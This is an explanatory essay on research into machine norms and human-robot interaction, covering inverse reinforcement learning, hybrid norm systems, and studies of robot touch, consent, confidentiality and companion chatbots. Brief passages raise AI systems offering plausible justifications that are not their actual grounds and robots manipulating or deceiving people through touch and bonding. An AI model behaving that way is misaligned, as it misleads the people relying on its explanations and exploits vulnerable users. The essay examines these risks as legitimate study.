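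A robot may not know whether the person it is watching follows norms or only pursues rewards, so Kasenberg and his colleagues also tested what happens when it looks for norms where there are none. They ran 50 trials on a four-by-four grid with a random reward in each square and a demonstrator that pursued only reward. In many trials, following the rules found by norm inference earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator got. The researchers compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, whether or not it does.

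However, they never showed norm inference recovering the consent norm. Temporal logic can express the norm, so the search could find it in principle, but they say this would take a long time in practice. The comparison is therefore lopsided, with IRL failing on the care task and norm inference doing well on a grid. Norm inference also needs a ready-made vocabulary. The simulated robot is told when consent has been given, whereas a real one would have to recognise it in what a patient says and does. They accept this point and note that IRL needs a similar vocabulary.

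### What language models change

The argument from memory is weaker now that large neural networks can treat whole histories as states, which Kasenberg and his colleagues thought obviously intractable. The networks do this by generalising from similar histories. A language model, for example, chooses each word based on the conversation so far, which may run to many thousands of words and which it has almost certainly never seen before. A model that has read "please stop" can still act on it many messages later, and although it may fail to, no theorem makes that failure inevitable.

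Training has changed too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores become the first model's reward. This still infers a reward from what people do, but their judgments can carry information that behavior alone does not, because a person rating answers can express disapproval of theft. Some developers, including Anthropic, also train models on written principles. These are closer to what Arnold asked for, because anyone can read and dispute them. But changing the principles doesn't change a model that has already been trained, and readers can't tell from the principles alone whether the model actually uses them to make decisions.

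The demand for norms that people can inspect and correct has held up better than the argument about memory. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) make a similar complaint about IRL and training on human feedback. They argue that both methods combine the standard of good behaviour with the system learning it, so developers can't correct the standard without retraining the system, and can't reuse the standard in another model. Unlike Arnold, they propose learning the reward separately, from expert data, and then letting people audit and patch it. The system isn't finished, but if the proposal works, people could correct a learned reward without writing any norms in logic.

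In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) doubt that a reward can replace reasons. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you stop to save a drowning child, the rescue outweighs the promise, but the promise still matters and explains why you owe your friend an apology. A single number for the rescue does not represent the two considerations separately. Knoks and Slavkovik add that an agent trained on human feedback can offer no real justification for a decision beyond "it maximized the reward". A language model can produce a fluent justification, but nobody can yet guarantee that it gives the grounds on which the model acted.

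### Later hybrids

Researchers have continued to build systems that combine rules with learning. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) cites both of Arnold's papers and divides norms into mandatory ones, such as traffic law, which a designer writes as rules, and social ones, which a program learns from data. The rules override any forbidden action. When the agent breaks a social norm, its "reputation" score drops, which reduces its rewards until it has behaved well for a while.

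They tested this on a simulated car crossing a busy junction. The simulated human drivers took about 22 seconds to cross. With the written rules alone, the car crossed legally in about 15 seconds, but accelerated very abruptly. With the learned norms alone, it accelerated like a human driver but drove through the junction without giving way. With both, it took about as long as the human drivers, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between its driving and theirs.

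The result supports the hybrid idea, with some qualifications. The "human" drivers were a computer model, and Varys and colleagues tried several settings for how quickly the agent regains its reputation before finding one that produced humanlike driving. The learned half is a neural network that nobody can readily inspect, so people could check the speed limit in such a system but not something like Arnold's norm about offering to take a guest's coat.

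Other work tries to make norms easier to change. According to AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), an earlier method that penalised violations required retraining whenever the norms changed, and could not guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. To address both problems, the new version treats each norm as a separate objective. Scheutz's laboratory has continued in the same direction with *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, which argues that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even when two of them conflict. An agent that has only learned which action to take cannot represent the conflict.

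Scheutz now prefers to speak of "norm alignment". In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, he said that machines do not have values, and that norms are more about social regulation than individual assessment. Opening an umbrella over his head in a meeting, for example, would break a norm without offending anyone's values. He would start a robot off with the law and a few broad principles, then let it learn local norms.

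He is wary of letting language models run robots. In 2024 he told Tufts Now that ChatGPT had credited him with a book he never wrote. Models have improved a great deal since, but his main argument is about how they work. A system that produces likely sequences gives no assurance that any particular sequence is true or safe. In a March 2025 talk for TU Wien CAIML, *Autonomous AI-Enabled Robots need Ethical Guardrails with Guarantees*, he called it dangerous and reckless to let such models generate a robot's actions without any checks. He accepted that they have many uses in a robot, so long as they are never solely in charge. Later that year, Lindahl (2025) reported that robots running on popular AI models had failed several tests of safety and discrimination. Newer models might pass those tests, but they would still need to be tested.

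Arnold and Scheutz themselves later took up a weakness of explicit norms in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023). They observe that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that no approach to machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, had yet dealt with this. Suppose a patient tells a care robot to stop washing her and then slips in the bath. A robot that stands by because she has withdrawn consent is following its rule but missing the point of it. A language model may do better here because it has learned from a vast record of people interpreting and bending rules, much the same record that Russell had in mind in 2015. A robot could use such a model to interpret its norms while the norms stay written down, where a nurse or an engineer can read and change them.

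## Touch, consent and explanation between people and robots

The norms that suit a person may not suit a robot, because people may expect the two to behave differently in the same situation. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz, Arnold and two colleagues reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that was about to kill four miners. In some versions a repairman, and in others a repair robot, could switch the train to a side track, where it would kill one.

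Participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to sacrifice one person for the four, and they blamed it more if it did nothing. They generally thought it permissible for the man to throw the switch, but they blamed him more for throwing it than for standing by. Malle and Scheutz found this difference in blame again in three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*

*Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that people want robots to decide whom to save by counting lives. In its eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, a rescuer had to save either one innocent accident victim or two people who were to blame for the accident. People judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern.

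All the participants had only read about the robot, and people do not treat real robots the way they expect to. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the public might react to news of such an accident than of how anyone would behave near the robot. They also don't show what the robot ought to do, since a majority can be wrong about blame.

### From dilemmas to living rooms

A trolley problem leaves out most of what Arnold finds difficult about robots. The agent encounters strangers once, for a few seconds, and knows exactly what each choice will bring. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz argue that scenarios with so little social or physical detail are poor guides to the problems ahead. They also criticise their own field, where most experiments had paired one person with one robot for a short task. They wanted to know how a robot's long-term presence affects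 people.

They imagine a robot in a family's living room. It pats shoulders and gives high fives, and its designers have programmed it to play the company jingle when someone touches it and looks happy. It plays a clapping game with a child, who makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration. A parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and motions for the child to sit in its warm lap.

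The robot has calmed an upset child, as a designer might sensibly want, and nobody is in danger. But it has also stepped in where the parent might have made peace with the child, and some of the happiest moments have come with an advertisement. A list of forbidden acts would probably not cover any of this. Arnold and Scheutz say researchers would have to follow such relationships over time to learn their effects. They also suggest testing whether a robot could steer the child toward other people in the room.

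Group decisions raise a different problem. In another of their scenarios, National Guard members and volunteers spend days or weeks patrolling flooded neighbourhoods with a robot, which often receives information that contradicts what the people report. It has to "decide" when to contradict them. If it is usually right, the team may begin to defer to it, although nobody has given it any authority. The way a team reaches a good decision could leave it worse at making later ones. Arnold and Scheutz propose studying this with puzzles like those in escape rooms, where researchers can record how a group deliberates as well as whether it gets out.

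These scenes, like the coal mine, are imaginary, and Arnold and Scheutz offer no data of their own about them. They also point out that such data would be hard to get, because it would be wrong to experiment on the frail or vulnerable people many of these robots are supposed to help. Researchers must instead test parts of the interaction on other people and hope that the results apply.

### Touch and intimacy

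Engineers make robots soft partly so that they can work near people without hurting them. In *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics*, Arnold and Scheutz (2017) warn that a body that invites touch may also manipulate, deceive or harm the person who touches it. A soft robot might look more harmless than it is, or tempt a child to punch it. They advise designers to discourage such destructive behaviour, and to model a user's intimacy with the robot on the bond people have with a tool rather than with another person.

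The advice about tools is harder to follow than it sounds. People grow attached to a thing because of what they have been through with it, and a designer cannot control that by choosing a different surface. Arnold and Scheutz note elsewhere that soldiers can find it painful to see a bomb-detecting robot destroyed, even though it is equipment. They also cite a finding that a warm coffee cup can make people more trusting. Larger studies have since failed to reproduce that effect, so researchers will have to test directly how a robot's warmth affects people.

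Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, tested a single gesture, a robot's gentle touch on a person's back. They recruited 400 Americans online and kept 332, dropping those who did not finish or who misreported whether the robot had touched anyone. Each participant watched one of eight videos in which a PR2, a large two-armed robot, asks a man or a woman to type information into a computer. When the screen goes black, the robot says either "That's OK, I know how to fix this" or "What did you do?", and in half the videos it touches the person as it speaks. An operator controlled the robot remotely.

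Viewers who saw the touch rated the robot's moral attitude higher, on questions such as whether it tried to be fair and looked out for the person. The touch affected these ratings slightly more than the robot's words did, though both effects were small. Even when the robot rebuked the man by asking what he had done, viewers rated its fairness at 3.65 out of 5 if it touched him and 2.66 if it did not.

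Viewers' confidence in the robot's skills rose from 3.28 to 3.92 when it touched the man, but fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.69, when it touched the woman. Female viewers especially had more confidence in a robot that did not touch the woman. The robot had a male-sounding voice, and Arnold and Scheutz suggest that viewers may have seen this as a man touching a woman at work. They had not predicted any particular gender effect, and some of the groups they compared contained only 12 people, so this part of the result needs to be replicated.

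A larger limitation is that the viewers were not touched themselves. Arnold and Scheutz defend the method by citing research that found observers interpret touch between people much as the people involved do. But Arnold and Scheutz asked viewers only about the robot's qualities, not whether the touch was acceptable.

In the first study by Law, Scheutz and Malle, people who observed a robot touching someone trusted it more and found it more comforting, but also found it more inappropriate. The touch seemed more inappropriate after a handshake, and even more so when viewers had information about what the robot was for, which also reduced their trust. These results suggest that it would be unwise for designers to conclude from the 2018 study alone that robots should touch people more often.

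Arnold and Scheutz also studied opinion about sex robots. Arnold told AI and Faith that a rash of opinion pieces had prompted them to find out whether the writers were judging wider opinion accurately. Their 2016 survey covered 100 Americans aged 20 to 61. According to the Foundation for Responsible Robotics' *Our Sexual Future with robots* (2017), two thirds of the men favoured using such robots and almost two thirds of the women opposed it. In *Intimacy, Bonding, and Sex Robots* (2017), Scheutz and Arnold expanded the survey and found similar differences between men and women.

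Men and women also differed on whether an encounter with a robot counts as sex, or as cheating if the person is married. Their answers also depended on the setting, such as whether a couple used the robot together. Respondents broadly agreed that nobody should make a sex robot in the form of a child. Arnold thought this might be a reason to reconsider the argument that child sex robots could keep paedophiles from harming real children. However, the respondents' agreement cannot show whether the robots could prevent that harm.

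Polls on sex robots vary so much that none deserves great weight. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics cites a 2013 poll of 1,000 American adults in which 9% said they would have sex with a robot. It also cites a study in which about 40% of 229 heterosexual men, after seeing pictures of sexualised robots, could imagine buying one now or within five years. The questions differed, and few people had ever encountered such a robot.

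Arnold and Scheutz came to think intimacy was a more useful subject than sex. A robot that bathes someone, helps them up after a fall or sits nearby while they sleep is also close to a vulnerable person, and far more people may one day need that kind of help.

### Consent, and the waiter's problem

In laboratory studies where a robot touches participants, researchers have often announced the touch beforehand or had participants touch the robot first. This addresses consent but changes the experience the researchers are trying to measure, and people outside the laboratory don't sign consent forms before a robot approaches them.

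In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) propose that consent should be a research subject in its own right, and they use social and legal doctrine to distinguish its kinds. In law, consent can permit what would otherwise be a wrong, such as a surgeon cutting open a patient. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that consent could likewise show how a robot might justify breaking a norm, and why the people around it might accept this.

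Arnold's example on The ConversAItion was a waiter clearing a plate. It is normally rude to take food away from someone sitting in front of it. A waiter is allowed to because the diner has consented, usually without saying anything. But a diner who puts down her fork may have finished, may have paused to talk, or may be wondering why nobody has taken the plate.

The simulated care robot never had to choose between asking for consent and guessing. A robot could ask every time, which would soon become tiresome, or guess and stop if the person objects. Guessing is reasonable when a mistake means taking someone's last chips, but not when the robot is about to undress a patient. The designer therefore has to know how bad a mistake would be before deciding which signals are enough.

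Consent also requires some understanding of what one is agreeing to, which is hard to ensure when people will negotiate with a robot even after being told it cannot understand them. On the podcast, Arnold praised the practice of having virtual assistants say what they are, but he warned that the longer a conversation continues, the more likely a person is to start attributing human qualities to the machine again. A patient might agree to a robot's company knowing that it is a machine, and find three weeks later that she hates to disappoint it. Someone should then ask for her consent again, because her first agreement did not cover that feeling.

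### One robot or many

It may also be unclear what she has agreed to talk to. Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The word "banana", for example, contains three tokens of a single type, the letter *a*. In *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) explore the ethical problems that arise because people can take a robot as either a general system or one particular machine.

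*Beyond Moral Dilemmas* presents a scenario in which a resident of a senior centre has started telling an attendant robot about her life, and her mood has improved. She relies on it to remember what she said last time. Staff rely on the same robot to report signs of distress and enforce the rules. The resident has been bringing in sugary food against the wishes of her family and doctors. One evening she asks the robot to stay late and keep a secret about her treatment, because she feels that nobody else will listen.

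She thinks of this as the robot that knows her. But if it shares data and software with other robots, she is also talking to a system, and what she says may reach machines and people she has never met. This ambiguity also affects blame. If the robot drops someone, it makes little sense to excuse it as one might excuse a tired nurse, because every copy may have the same fault.

Arnold and Scheutz do not think this case has a neat solution. They suggest that the robot might do better to state the limits of its confidentiality, even if this disappoints the resident. They also distinguish a robot that retains what it hears from one that only listens. The second kind would suit someone who wants no record, but this resident values being remembered and the staff still need their reports, so the robot cannot fully serve all of these interests.

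Chatbots have since made the problem familiar. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend. They felt attached to a particular companion, but one decision by the company had changed it for everyone. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

### Explaining in time to matter

When AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat the human world champion at Go, some of its moves puzzled experts. On The ConversAItion, Arnold said that AlphaGo didn't have to explain them, since only winning mattered. But people who share a street or a restaurant with a robot need to know what it is doing so that they can respond.

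An explanation given after an interaction, even a long one that comes a week later, helps an engineer find a fault or an investigator assign responsibility. An explanation given during the interaction has to come while the listener can still change what happens, and be about something she can act on. If a diner asks why the robot is reaching for her plate, "you put your fork down" is a good answer because she can reply that she hasn't finished. A printout of everything that influenced the robot's arm would be more complete but wouldn't help her.

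In *Explaining in Time* (2021), Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that a social robot should be able to explain what caused its action, what purpose the action served and which norms it recognised. They insist that the explanation describe how the robot actually decided, and they object to plausible accounts constructed after the fact. This requirement competes with the need to be brief. Someone leading a search during a flood may have time for only one sentence about which house to search first. But a false explanation can do more damage at that moment than in a later report, because the leader will act on it.

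### Care, companions and *Her*

Arnold has suggested that a care robot may sometimes help more if it detects less about the patient. Parkinson's disease can paralyse the face, so that patients cannot easily show what they feel. He told AI and Faith that the Tufts laboratory, working with occupational therapists and patients, had explored whether a robot that did not read emotion from faces might take some pressure off them. The idea is promising, though he described it as a possibility and not a result. He concluded that designers must consider what a robot cannot do as carefully as what it can.

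The judgment of any such robot also depends on what it is compared with. Discussing alarm over iPal, a robot meant for childcare, Arnold and Scheutz ask whether it should be compared with a babysitter or a tablet. A companion robot may compare poorly with a good nurse but more favorably with a television, and a care home that buys one may not have been choosing between the robot and a nurse.

Arnold misjudged how soon a machine without a body could be good company. In the AI and Faith interview, which probably dates from about 2019, he discussed *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with an operating system. Arnold said that an AI with the operating system's subtlety of voice, humour and psychological insight might arrive no sooner than the ability to inhabit John Malkovich's body, the premise of another film by the same director. He argued that such fantasies ignore how much tacit knowledge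 people use with each other, even to stand next to someone or to know when to let them finish speaking.

He was wrong about conversation. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's voices after Johansson complained that it sounded like hers. His experience with robots may have misled him, since the character in *Her* has no body.

But Arnold also said that falling in love was an extreme case, and suggested first asking how even basic bonding could expose people to deception and manipulation. He added that people do not necessarily interact more with a more capable machine. Both remarks have held up better than the forecast. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. In a four-week trial the same year, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT. Those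 who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers had randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavier use as well as a result of it.

By April 2023 Arnold was researching what care settings require of a robot's explicit reasoning and instructions, but his earlier warning about long conversations also applies directly to companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required these chatbots to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours. If Arnold is right, repeating the notice is sensible, but three hours is a long gap in which a user could forget it.
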